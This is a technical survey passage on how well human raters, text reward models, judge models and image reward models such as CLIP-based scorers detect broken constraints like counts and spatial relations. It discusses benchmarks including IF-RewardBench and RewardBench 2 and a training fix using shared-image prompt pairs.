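Counting was the hardest skill for three of the four generators when raters answered yes/no questions, and it was among the hardest when they marked words. But on the Likert scale, many skills looked about equally difficult. Overall scores may therefore understate counting errors, although the paper does not report how much weight raters gave to a wrong count.

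It also doesn't report agreement on counting separately, but its examples suggest that agreement depends on how difficult the prompt is. "Two mushrooms" and "five cats" are among the prompts with high agreement. One with low agreement places soup behind a cheese platter, to the left of some wine glasses and below the crackers. Among the skill prompts, those with low agreement averaged 82 characters, compared with 21 for those with high agreement.

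All the itemised methods had problems of their own. For a scene with more shirts than pizzas, raters agreed that the quantity was wrong but marked different words. For "a church without a steeple", one generated question was whether the church had a steeple, so the expected answer of "yes" would have been wrong. Likert scores could also reflect other considerations. One rater took a point off a correct picture of a giraffe, perhaps because it was in greyscale.

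### Overall and itemised verdicts from the same people

Wiles and colleagues mostly compared methods with each other. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators score how well each picture matched its prompt overall, from 1 to 5, and then mark in the same sitting whether each element of the prompt was right. The dataset covers 40,000 pictures by 20 generators, for 4,000 prompts that GPT-4 had split into elements such as "cat", "red" or "two". Three people judged every picture, and up to three more did so if the first scores differed by two points or more.

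The share of correct elements and the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.73 on the test pictures (0.78 for synthetic prompts and 0.69 for prompts from real users), so the two are clearly related but not interchangeable. Elements that specify a count had the lowest match rate of any category, at 28%, compared with 51% for spatial relations and 64% for colours.

Several things may explain why the correlation was not higher. The share of correct elements gives a wrong count the same weight as a missing object, but raters may not. The list can omit something a rater noticed, such as the general style of a picture. Annotators also gave the overall score first, so they may not have looked at every element before giving it. A regression with a separate weight for each category would show whether a wrong count lowers the overall score less than a wrong colour does, but not whether this is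 because raters notice wrong counts less often or because they mind them less.

### When raters are told to ignore appeal

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) shows how well people can do when they are told to judge only whether a picture matches the prompt. The study uses pairs of pictures in which the correct one is unusual and the wrong one is typical. In one example, the picture should contain an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but has an error in the branch. Across the dataset, the errors concern counts, colours, positions or similar details.

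Six people judged 900 pairs of pictures. Their instructions were to check the stated details and not to favour a picture for being common, realistic or attractive unless the prompt required it. The majority chose the correct picture in 91% of pairs about animals, 86% of pairs about people and 82% of pairs about objects. Some of the other cases may be labelling errors, because vision-language models had decided which pictures were correct. A human evaluator disagreed with 14% of the models' decisions on another sample.

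So people can usually find such errors when they know what to look for, at least in simple scenes with small numbers. Roy and colleagues do not report accuracy for counts separately. They also had no comparison group that was only asked to choose the better picture, so we can't tell from the study how much difference the instructions made.

Automatic scorers did much worse on the same pairs:

| Scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
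|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore, a reward model | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2, a reward model | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward, a reward model | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5 as a judge model | 56% | 51% | 54% |

PickScore and HPSv2 usually preferred the typical picture even though it was wrong. CLIPScore did just as badly, although its underlying model learned from pictures and captions rather than preferences, so the human choices that PickScore and HPSv2 learned from may not explain the error. The figures for GPT-5 may be somewhat too low, because it rated each picture on a four-point scale and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. People saw both pictures together, which makes differences easier to spot.

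The researchers also trained a small vision-language model on 12,000 such pairs, and its accuracy rose to between 91% and 98%. However, the correct picture always had the less typical subject, so a model could score well by choosing cockroaches over cats without counting branches. The trained model's chance-corrected agreement with people's choices remained low, at around 0.2. But it beat the other scorers on Winoground, a separate test of matching pictures to captions, so it probably learned more than to pick the less typical subject.

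### Telling the explanations apart

An itemised answer from a different person shows whether the fault is detectable, but not whether the original rater detected it. A better test would take the same rater through three steps: choose an answer, answer a direct question about the constraint, and then have a chance to change the choice. For a rater who at first chose the eight-step answer, the likely results are:

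| Explanation | Answer to "Are there exactly seven steps?" | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look | no (correct) | may change to the seven-step answer |
| Looked and erred | yes (wrong) | stays the same |
| Cared more about something else | no (correct) | stays the same |

The test is not perfect. Someone who miscounted at a glance may count properly when asked and so look like someone who never counted. People may also infer from the question that the number matters and change a choice they would otherwise have kept. And a rater who never counted may keep the eight-step answer after deciding that the extra step doesn't matter.

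Some raters may also wrongly answer "yes" because they consider eight steps close enough. *InFoBench*, a test of instruction following, addresses this by giving its human annotators strict rules. Under these rules, as adapted in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), annotators must answer "no" if even one sentence breaks a requirement to use the second person in every sentence.

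*JudgeProfile* (2026) comes close to the first two steps. Seven raters gave an overall preference on 23 pairs of answers and then judged two or three attributes of each pair. Agreement on the preference fell as low as 40% for some pairs, while agreement on attributes never fell below 58%. People can see much the same things in two answers and still disagree about which is better. The researchers chose most of these pairs because judge models disagreed about them, so the results do not show how common this pattern is.

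Researchers can also plant a violation by showing raters two answers that are identical except for one extra step, so that tone and layout can't affect the choice. A rater who then chooses at random either didn't notice the step or doesn't care about the number of steps. *DramaGrow* (2026), a study of how well judge models assess drama scripts, mixed 30 pairs with deliberate changes into 66 ordinary ones without telling its five raters which were which. For each pair, the raters recorded a preference, one main reason and a quotation as evidence, and could also report a fatal flaw. With this format, a rater who reported an extra step as a flaw but still chose that answer would clearly have had other priorities. A rater who didn't mention the step might still have noticed it, because there was room for only one main reason.

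Some of the most carefully labelled data leaves out conflicts between following instructions and good style. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judge models, annotators judged each answer on every constraint. They then removed ambiguous pairs, including those in which the answer that followed the instructions less well had the better style. This makes the test cleaner, but the removed pairs are the ones that would show how people weigh a broken constraint against better style.

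Repeating a comparison could also help, since raters should make the same choice again if it reflects a firm priority, but may not if they only glanced at the answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Because ordinary choices vary this much, a single reversal is weak evidence about whether a rater counted the steps, and researchers would need many repeats per person to tell a firm priority from chance.

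## Whether text reward models detect broken constraints

Researchers can test a finished reward model without knowing what its raters noticed. They give it several answers to the same prompt, some of which break a constraint, and see whether the compliant answers get higher scores. *IF-RewardBench*, from March 2026, covers more kinds of instruction and constraint than earlier benchmarks. It tests eight reward models and 14 general language models acting as judges. The judges rank answers either by comparing whole answers or by going through a checklist of the constraints.

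### How the test ranks answers

The test has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests and 202 continue a conversation in which earlier constraints still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and takes priority over what the user says.

For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers, which tend to be similar in style and general quality because they come from the same model. Programs checked the constraints that came with a suitable script. Two people independently judged each answer on the remaining constraints, and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 6,011 answers.

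One answer ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Four answers to the cold-brew prompt might look like this:

| Answer | Exactly seven steps | Steps in order | No needless warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | no | yes |

A ranks above the other three, and B and C rank above D. B and C are not ranked against each other because each meets a constraint that the other breaks, so the researchers never had to decide whether a wrong count is worse than a wrong order. Annotators then reviewed each pair and kept the 9,145 (71%) on which both reviewers agreed. The better answer is the longer one in 49% of these pairs, so a model cannot do well just by favouring longer answers.

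The main measure is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all ranked pairs.

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. In the cold-brew example, which has five ranked pairs, a judge that put B above A but got the other four pairs right would have a tau of (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2. The test uses tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties, so this conversion is approximate.

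### Reward models, judges and people

| Model | Type | Tau, whole answers | Tau, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | judge | – | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | judge | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | judge | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | judge | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | judge | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | reward model | 0.133 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 0.124 | – |
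| RRM-32B | reward model | 0.072 | – |

The best reward model put about 57% of pairs in the right order, not far above chance. Gemini-3-Flash scored about 76% when it compared whole answers. People scored about 88%, but they worked from a checklist. The researchers did not ask anyone to rank whole answers without one, so these results don't show how much people miss when nobody points out the constraints.

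The checklist raised the average score of every judge in the table that did both tasks, but much of the gain came from conversations and system prompts. On single requests, GPT-5-mini scored almost the same with the checklist (0.523) as without it (0.521), and Gemini-3-Flash fell slightly from 0.589 to 0.561. In longer conversations, Gemini-3-Flash rose from 0.460 to 0.599 and GLM-4.6 from 0.263 to 0.428. A checklist therefore seems to help strong judges mainly by showing which constraints apply. Annotators had corrected these checklists by hand, so an automatically generated list might help less.

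Judges have particular trouble when the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points and the user then asks for exactly five. The correct answer has three, but several judges preferred the one with five. On the roughly 50 instructions from the same source, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 and the best reward model −0.489. These models may have applied the wrong rule rather than miscounted. If every instruction has equal weight, leaving this group out would raise the reward model's average to about 0.18 and GLM-4.6's to about 0.33, so most of the gap would remain.

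The gap looks smaller when the models only have to pick one good answer. The researchers had 12 judges and three reward models choose the best of eight answers to each of 300 new prompts. When judging whole answers, GPT-5-mini chose answers that met 85.7% of the constraints on average, compared with 83.7% for GLM-4.6 and 81.7% for the best reward model. Eight of the 12 judges did better when judging whole answers than when using the checklist, though by two points at most. This may be because a checklist often gives several answers the same score, in which case the researchers used the average quality of the tied answers.

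Other comparisons suggest that splitting a judgement into parts does not always improve it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) used matched prompts to test how accurately four models judge whether a reference text supports an answer. On one dataset, judging the answer as a whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate than judging its claims separately. On another, judging the claims separately was at least as accurate for every model.

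How the judge uses the criteria may matter as much as having them. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge model a written procedure for choosing which criteria, checklists and tools to use, and for recording evidence on each point. On IF-RewardBench, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.411 when it compared answers directly, and Skill-RM scored 0.524. On three broader tests, simply adding the same kinds of material to the model's prompt lowered its average from 83.9 to 81.0, while the procedure raised it to 86.2.

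### Spotting a violation

IF-RewardBench also measures how well judges and people decide whether an answer meets a single constraint. Precision P is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall R is the share of real violations that the judge reports. The F1 score for violations is 2PR / (P + R). A separate F1 score covers constraints that the answer meets.

| Judge | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint broken |
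|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.845 | 0.335 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because the answers meet 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 there and zero on violations, and Llama-3.3-70B's scores are close to this. Even people working from a checklist missed some violations or reported false ones.

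Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst on constraints involving style or playing a role in a given situation, and these were also where they fell furthest behind people. An exact number of steps is therefore one of the easier things for a judge to verify, if it is asked to. The judges' instructions also allowed some leeway on length, so when a prompt asked for 100 words, anything from 90 to 110 counted as correct.

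Constraints that involve a sequence or a condition were harder. In the test, a Chain is a sequence of tasks, such as giving the year the *Mona Lisa* was created, then describing the background, and finally summarising its impact. A Selection is a conditional, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. To judge a Selection, a model has to work out which branch applies and then check whether the answer follows it, and it can make a mistake at either step.

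Judges had more difficulty with both kinds than with a single constraint or several that apply at once. This is only indirect evidence about ordering, because each task in a Chain can have its own constraints, which give judges more to check. The results by type also come only from judges with checklists. A reward model gives one score for the whole answer, so IF-RewardBench doesn't show whether reward models judge counts more accurately than conditions.

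Judges did worse when an instruction contained more constraints and when stronger models had written the answers. Their verdicts also vary between runs, which is a bigger problem when developers use the verdicts as rewards. When GLM-4.6 judged with a checklist, taking a majority vote over five runs raised its tau from 0.422 to 0.484.

### An earlier test with one added constraint

Reward models were already visibly weak on exact instructions in 2025. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took 160 prompts from real users and added a constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". Each prompt has four answers by the same language model, and a program confirms that exactly one obeys the constraint. A reward model passes if it scores that answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

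The leading reward models scored between 35% and 45% on precise instructions but did very well on other parts of the test. One built on Llama 3.1 70B got 41.9% on precise instructions, 96.4% on safety, and 90.3% on telling a relevant answer from off-topic ones.

At that time, general models acting as judges were not clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3%, GPT-4.1 39.7% and GPT-4o 33.1%. Judges have improved quickly since then. *IF-RewardBench* reports that the strongest are approaching saturation on this test when they compare two answers at a time. Picking the best of four is harder, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4% on that task and GPT-5-mini 71.3%.

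Reward models have improved too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of them on 26 million comparisons with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 learned only from overall preferences, yet it scored 66.2% on precise instructions, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The base model made a large difference, since the same data and method produced a score of 49.1% with Qwen3-8B.

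The same reward model scored only 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, about half of GLM-4.6's score, yet it beat GLM-4.6 by 64.4% to 51.3% in the researchers' rerun of the precise-instruction test. Its skill seems to carry over poorly from prompts with one added constraint to longer requests with several. A reward model could do well on the first kind of prompt if its training data contained many similar examples, and still lack a general rule that an answer should do what the prompt says.

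### Whether preference labels are the cause

It would be easy to conclude that reward models miss constraints because they learned from overall preferences. But the judges they lose to are different models, often newer and much larger. IF-RewardBench includes some reward models whose base model, or a close relative of it, also took the test as a judge, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Base model | General model, whole answers | General model, checklist | Reward model, whole answers |
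|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.133 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.124 |

The 8B reward model did better than the general model it came from, even when the general model had a checklist. In the 70B row, the judge is Llama 3.3 and the reward model comes from Llama 3.1, so the two don't match exactly. The reward model again ranked whole answers better, but the judge did much better with a checklist. Neither row suggests that preference training made a model less sensitive to constraints. A reward model trained the same way from a model as capable as Gemini-3-Flash might do far better, but the test does not include one.

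Judges also had the advantage of being told to put compliance first and to disregard length where it had no bearing on the instructions. A model that outputs a single score gets no such guidance and rates answers by whatever its training rewarded. If it put little weight on constraints, it would do poorly on this test even if it could recognise every violation. In the check-rate model from earlier, labels with a 5% check rate give the constraint a weight of 0.08. If the general appeal of answers varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reward model trained on those labels would put about 54.5% of pairs in the right order, for a tau of 0.09. A check rate of 8% would give 0.13, about what the best reward model scored. Rare checking could therefore account for the result, but so could a reward model's inability to count reliably.

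Judges can also reason before giving a verdict, whereas most reward models score an answer directly. This difference does not seem to explain the gap on whole answers. GLM-4.6 scored 0.253 with reasoning turned off, close to its 0.270 with reasoning on. Two reward models that reason first, RRM-32B and RM-R1, scored only 0.072 and 0.052. Reasoning mattered much more with a checklist, where turning it off cut GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.284.

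Inattentive people cannot be the whole explanation either, because language models made many of the labels. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two datasets, one of which consists of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself did little better than chance on precise instructions. Most of the comparisons used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 were also filtered and labelled automatically, guided by a smaller set that people had verified.

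Malik and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment by training reward models with different combinations of data and base model. Scores on precise instructions ranged from 31.9% to 45.0%. Neither dataset was consistently better, and the 70B models did no better than the best 8B ones. With 160 prompts, each score has a standard error of about four points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. All the models learned from overall comparisons, so the results don't show how they would have done with separate labels for each constraint.

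The most relevant evidence on labelling comes from Liu and colleagues, who had the same annotators judge three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. They then used each set to improve the same reward model, which started with an average of 71.0 on general tests:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| the same, plus notes on what a good answer needed and a guideline for that pair | +1.1 |
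| the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

In every condition, the label recorded only which answer was better, so the gain came from how the annotators reached their choice. This fits the idea that a careful comparison can teach much more than a quick one, even if the form of the label stays the same. But the evidence is indirect, because the tools mainly helped with facts and code, and the tests covered far more than structural constraints. An annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes.

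Reward models that output a single score sometimes outperform judges. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), such models were among the best at assessing long answers, while many strong general models ranked in the middle. General models were clearly better only on mathematical reasoning, where they exceeded 90% accuracy and most of the others scored about 70%.

To test properly whether overall preferences are the cause, researchers would use one base model and one set of prompts and answers, and randomly assign raters to three groups. The first group would choose the better answer, the second would answer a question about each constraint before choosing, and the third would give only the separate verdicts on each constraint. Training a separate single-score reward model on each of the first two groups' choices would show the effect of checking. Training another model to predict the second group's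 separate verdicts, and comparing it with the one trained on that group's choices, would show the effect of using separate verdicts instead of overall choices as labels. Each group should get the same total rating time, since raters who answer more questions will get through fewer pairs.

The test set would need separate results for counting, ordering and conditional constraints. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 57% to 62% takes about 1,500 pairs of each type if the models are tested on different pairs, and probably fewer if they are tested on the same ones. The test set should also include pairs in which the more appealing answer breaks a constraint. IF-RewardBench removed such pairs, and RewardBench 2 avoided constraints that made the answers much worse. Reward models' low scores on these benchmarks therefore come from cases where appeal gave relatively little reason to prefer the wrong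 answer.

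## Whether image reward models can count and read arrangement

Su and colleagues give an image reward model one picture and two prompts, only one of which describes the picture correctly, and check which prompt gets the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. A picture of a cake might come with "a cake with three candles" and "a cake with four candles". Because the picture is the same for both prompts, a reward model can't pass by scoring only how attractive the picture is.

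The tests were built from existing benchmarks. WhatsUp and CV-Relation cover positions, such as whether one object is above another, and CV-Count and CountBench cover the number of objects. Winoground pairs captions that describe the same things in different arrangements, and the Swap part of SugarCrepe exchanges two objects or their attributes. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

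| Model | WhatsUp | CV-Relation | CV-Count | CountBench | Swap | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (no preference training) | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 55.4 |
| PickScore | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 54.6 |
| HPSv2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 79.9 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| ImageReward | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 56.8 |
| HPSv3 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 66.9 |
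| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (no preference training) | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 95.7 | 83.4 |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward score at chance on positions and only slightly above chance on CV-Count. They do better on CountBench, whose pictures are probably easier. Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues, who created CountBench in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), note that its pictures with high counts are often simple, flat collections of objects.

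CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, is just as poor at judging positions, even though it wasn't trained on preference labels. As in the test by Roy and colleagues, those labels can't be the only cause of the weakness.

### Why the older scores lose the arrangement

PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. CLIP learned this by matching each picture to its caption among many others.

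The nouns are usually enough for that task. "A dog to the left of a bicycle" is mostly compared with captions about things like kitchens and beaches, and hardly ever with "a bicycle to the left of a dog". In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions, or cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models still matched pictures and captions nearly as well as before. A model can therefore succeed in this training while treating a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection that doesn't record which object is on the left. Given a choice between "the grass is eating the horse" and the correct caption, BLIP, a similar model, gave the wrong one an 81% probability.

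Numbers are scarce in image captions. Paiss and colleagues found that captions for images of more than six objects usually had a phrase such as "a group of" instead of an exact number. After filtering, they had about a thousand times as many usable examples for "two" as for "ten". People who write captions, like people who compare outputs, often don't count, and reward models built on CLIP start from a model trained on captions with few exact counts.

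There may also be a limit in the geometry. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, prove that no scoring space of this kind can represent basic content correctly and also handle attributes, spatial relations or negation. Their first step is to work out where a picture of two objects should go. It should be close to each object and far from everything else, and the best such position is proportional to a sum:

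v(dog and bicycle) ∝ v(dog) + v(bicycle).

Addition gives the same result in either order, so the sum can't encode which object is on the left. The sum is also the same for "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle".

However, the encoders retain information that the score misses. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour or other attribute from CLIP's numbers for scenes with two objects. The classifiers were right 95% to 100% of the time for both pictures and captions. But CLIP picked the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 58% of the time. The numbers for pictures and captions both contained the information but encoded it differently, so comparing them lost it. Training a single matrix to realign the captions'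 numbers raised accuracy on one dataset from 58% to 95% without changing CLIP.

This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the impossibility proof, since the corrected system still compares one list per picture with one per caption. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues look for the position that best separates every concept, while the test only requires the right caption to score above the wrong one. Realignment also made the model slightly worse at recognising single objects. The classifiers tested only attributes, so the result may not carry over to positions or counts. Their accuracy on pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

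ImageReward builds on BLIP and combines the words with parts of the picture before it produces a score. It gets 83.9% on Swap, against 64.9% for PickScore, but it is still at chance on positions. A better way of combining picture and text does not help a model read arrangement if its training never required it to.

### What preference training takes away

HPSv3's developers started from a much better model, the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained it on more than a million preference pairs. Su and colleagues scored images with the original model by asking it whether each was a good image of the prompt and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Across eight tests with shared images, the average fell from 89.4% for the original model to 76.5% for HPSv3, while accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 56.6% to 66.8%. The largest fall, 23.5 points, was on Swap.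 On counting, the score fell 7.8 points on CV-Count but rose about one point on CountBench.

Another team had made HPSv3, so Su and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageRewardDB, a standard set of human preferences between pictures. They then repeated the training with extra pairs, described below. The last column shows the results of this second training.

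| Test | Before training | Preference pairs only | With extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Relation | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| SugarCrepe Swap | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| SugarCrepe Replace | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe Add | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| CV-Count | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
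| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of the eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

Preference training lowered the visual average by seven points, nearly all of it in composition and position. The average on the six tests of those skills fell from 90.0% to 80.9%, while the two counting tests fell by less than a point. CV-Count started near chance, so it had little room to fall, but CountBench had plenty of room and did not fall. Preference training made this model neither worse nor better at counting, even though the model trained on about 120,000 pairs three times.

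A second model of similar size, SmolVLM2, showed much the same pattern. Its visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%, with the largest loss on WhatsUp (16.6 points). It lost about three points on one counting test and gained one point on the other.

Some of this loss may come from the change in how the score is produced rather than from forgetting. Before training, the score came from the model's own "Yes" answer, and afterwards it came from a new layer that learned only from preferences. The model might still recognise positions internally while the new layer ignores them, much as CLIP's score fails to use what its encoders contain. Su and colleagues found that visual accuracy was lower early in training than later, which fits this explanation better than gradual erasure. Classifiers like those of Koishigarina and colleagues could test whether the knowledge is still there. The effect on users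 of the reward is the same either way, but knowledge that remains in the model should be easier to recover.

### Remedies that did not work

Su and colleagues first tried training on the same preferences in ways that change the model less. One was LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Another was to train only the last four layers instead of the last nine. Both methods preserved slightly more visual accuracy, but still well below the original model's, and both predicted preferences less well.

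They also averaged the weights of the original and trained models in various proportions, which sometimes helps a model keep old skills while it learns new ones. On the visual tests, the averaged models scored below a straight line between the original and trained models' scores, especially when the mix was mostly the original model. This could be another sign of a mismatch with the new layer, which always came from the trained model.

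The most successful of these attempts dropped the new layer and trained the probability of "Yes" directly. Visual accuracy stayed near its original level at first and later declined mildly, but preference accuracy was about two points lower than with the new layer. This may be partly because the two probabilities go directly into the Bradley–Terry loss. Since they can differ by at most 1, the model can't predict a preference with more than σ(1) ≈ 73% confidence. Using the log-odds of "Yes" instead would remove that cap, but Su and colleagues do not report trying it.

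### One picture with two prompts

Their own solution was to change the data. They added training pairs with the same form as the test, one picture with a right and a wrong prompt, and called them CrossPairs. A short derivation shows why such shared-image pairs might teach something that ordinary pairs do not. Split the reward into two parts,

r(picture, prompt) = a(picture) + m(picture, prompt),

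where a is the picture's average score over all prompts, which covers its general appeal, and m is whatever depends on the match with this prompt. In an ordinary pair, raters see pictures x and y for one prompt c, and the loss depends on

r(x, c) − r(y, c) = [a(x) − a(y)] + [m(x, c) − m(y, c)].

Training can reduce the loss through either bracket. In a shared-image pair, the picture x stays the same and the prompt changes, so the loss depends on

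r(x, right) − r(x, wrong) = m(x, right) − m(x, wrong).

The appeal term a(x) appears twice with opposite signs, so it and its gradient cancel. Changing how the model scores an image's appeal therefore cannot reduce this loss.

Suppose raters choose a polished picture with the right number of candles over a plain one with the wrong number, and the reward model can't count but already scores the polished picture 1.5 points higher. It predicts the choice with 82% confidence from appeal alone. The Bradley–Terry gradient is proportional to one minus that confidence, so only 18% of the possible signal is left. With a shared-image pair, the same model gives both prompts equal scores, so its confidence is 50% and the signal is nearly three times as strong. The model can use that signal only by connecting the prompt to the picture.

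The wording of the prompts can still affect the comparison, because a model could learn that some captions are more plausible than others and choose the right one without the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found this flaw in older tests, where the wrong captions included "The grass is eating the horse". Programs that judged only grammar or plausibility, without the pictures, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. For their own test, they had ChatGPT write sensible wrong captions and then balanced the set so that these text-only clues no longer helped.

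Numbers can give the same kind of clue. Paiss and colleagues warn that if "two" is far more common than "ten", a model can reduce its loss by always favouring the common number. Their training loss for counting has the Bradley–Terry form, comparing a picture's true caption with a copy of that caption that has the wrong number. CLIP's accuracy at choosing among nine numbers on CountBench rose from 31.7% to 75.9% after this training. It reached 44.3% with the same counting examples but without the paired loss, and 49.8% with the paired loss but poorly filtered examples, whose labels were less reliable.

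Pairs of this kind can also teach a rule that is too broad. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, studied models trained on original captions and altered ones that were always wrong. The models learned to score altered captions lower even when they kept the original meaning. Adding rewordings that preserve the meaning to the training data should reduce this problem. Su and colleagues do not test whether their model has this problem.

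### What the added pairs changed

Shared-image pairs made up about 24% of the final training data. Su and colleagues made them from existing datasets, so they needed no new pictures or human labels:

| Source | Pairs | How the wrong prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | 10,318 | the number is one too high or too low |
| SpatialSense | 9,712 | a relation is reversed, such as left for right |
| CLEVR | 8,750 | two objects exchange attributes |
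| VSR | 6,664 | a relation is reversed |
| ColorSwap | 2,000 | two objects exchange colours |
| ImageRewardDB | 119,765 | ordinary pairs: one prompt, two pictures |

The visual average returned to 85.3%, almost exactly its original level. The counting tests rose well above their original levels, to 71.7% and 90.2%, while the six tests of composition and position recovered to only 86.8%, about three points below the original model. CV-Relation fell further, from 78.9% to 74.5%, although over 16,000 of the added pairs were about spatial relations. WhatsUp, which also covers positions, recovered completely, so the effect of the added pairs evidently depended on how a test presents spatial relations. On SmolVLM2, the pairs recovered a little over 60% of the drop in the average and did not improve CountBench.

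The model trained with the added pairs was much better at counting and reading positions than the one trained without them, but both predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy. Su and colleagues welcome this result because the improvement did not reduce accuracy on preferences. The result also suggests that the votes in ImageRewardDB contain little information about structure. Either few of the prompts had constraints on number or position, or raters seldom based their choices on them.

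The pairs did help with a reward model's main task, comparing two pictures for one prompt. On MJ-Bench, where people labeled which of two generated pictures better matches a prompt, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting, from 67.1% to 75.0% on spatial relations, and from 62.4% to 68.0% overall. Both pictures have the same prompt, so a preference for certain wordings could not have produced the gain.

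The material and the format both seem to matter. In another run, the researchers kept the same sources but trained the model to answer questions about the pictures, such as how many objects there were, alongside the usual preference training. This raised the visual average to 82.2%, a little over half the improvement from the pairs, and preference accuracy was one point lower.

The effect on generated pictures was modest when the reward model was used only to select among them. When it chose the best of 50 pictures from the generator SD-Turbo, the score on GenEval, the object-detector test, was 64.5%, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model. For FLUX.1-Schnell, the scores were 78.1% and 75.7%. With four or eight candidates, the lead over the next-best model was within the noise. Without the added pairs, the same reward model was usually only slightly worse at selection, and for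 some combinations of generator and number of candidates it was no worse.

The pairs mattered more in reinforcement learning than in selection. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds of training with the full reward model. With the reward model trained only on preferences, its score fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. Unlike selection, training can push the generator towards whatever the reward overrates. The full model led rival reward models by 5.5 points, averaged over both generators. Su and colleagues deliberately started from weak settings, which left much room for improvement, and they give no error bars for these runs.

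### Pairs built around spatial relations

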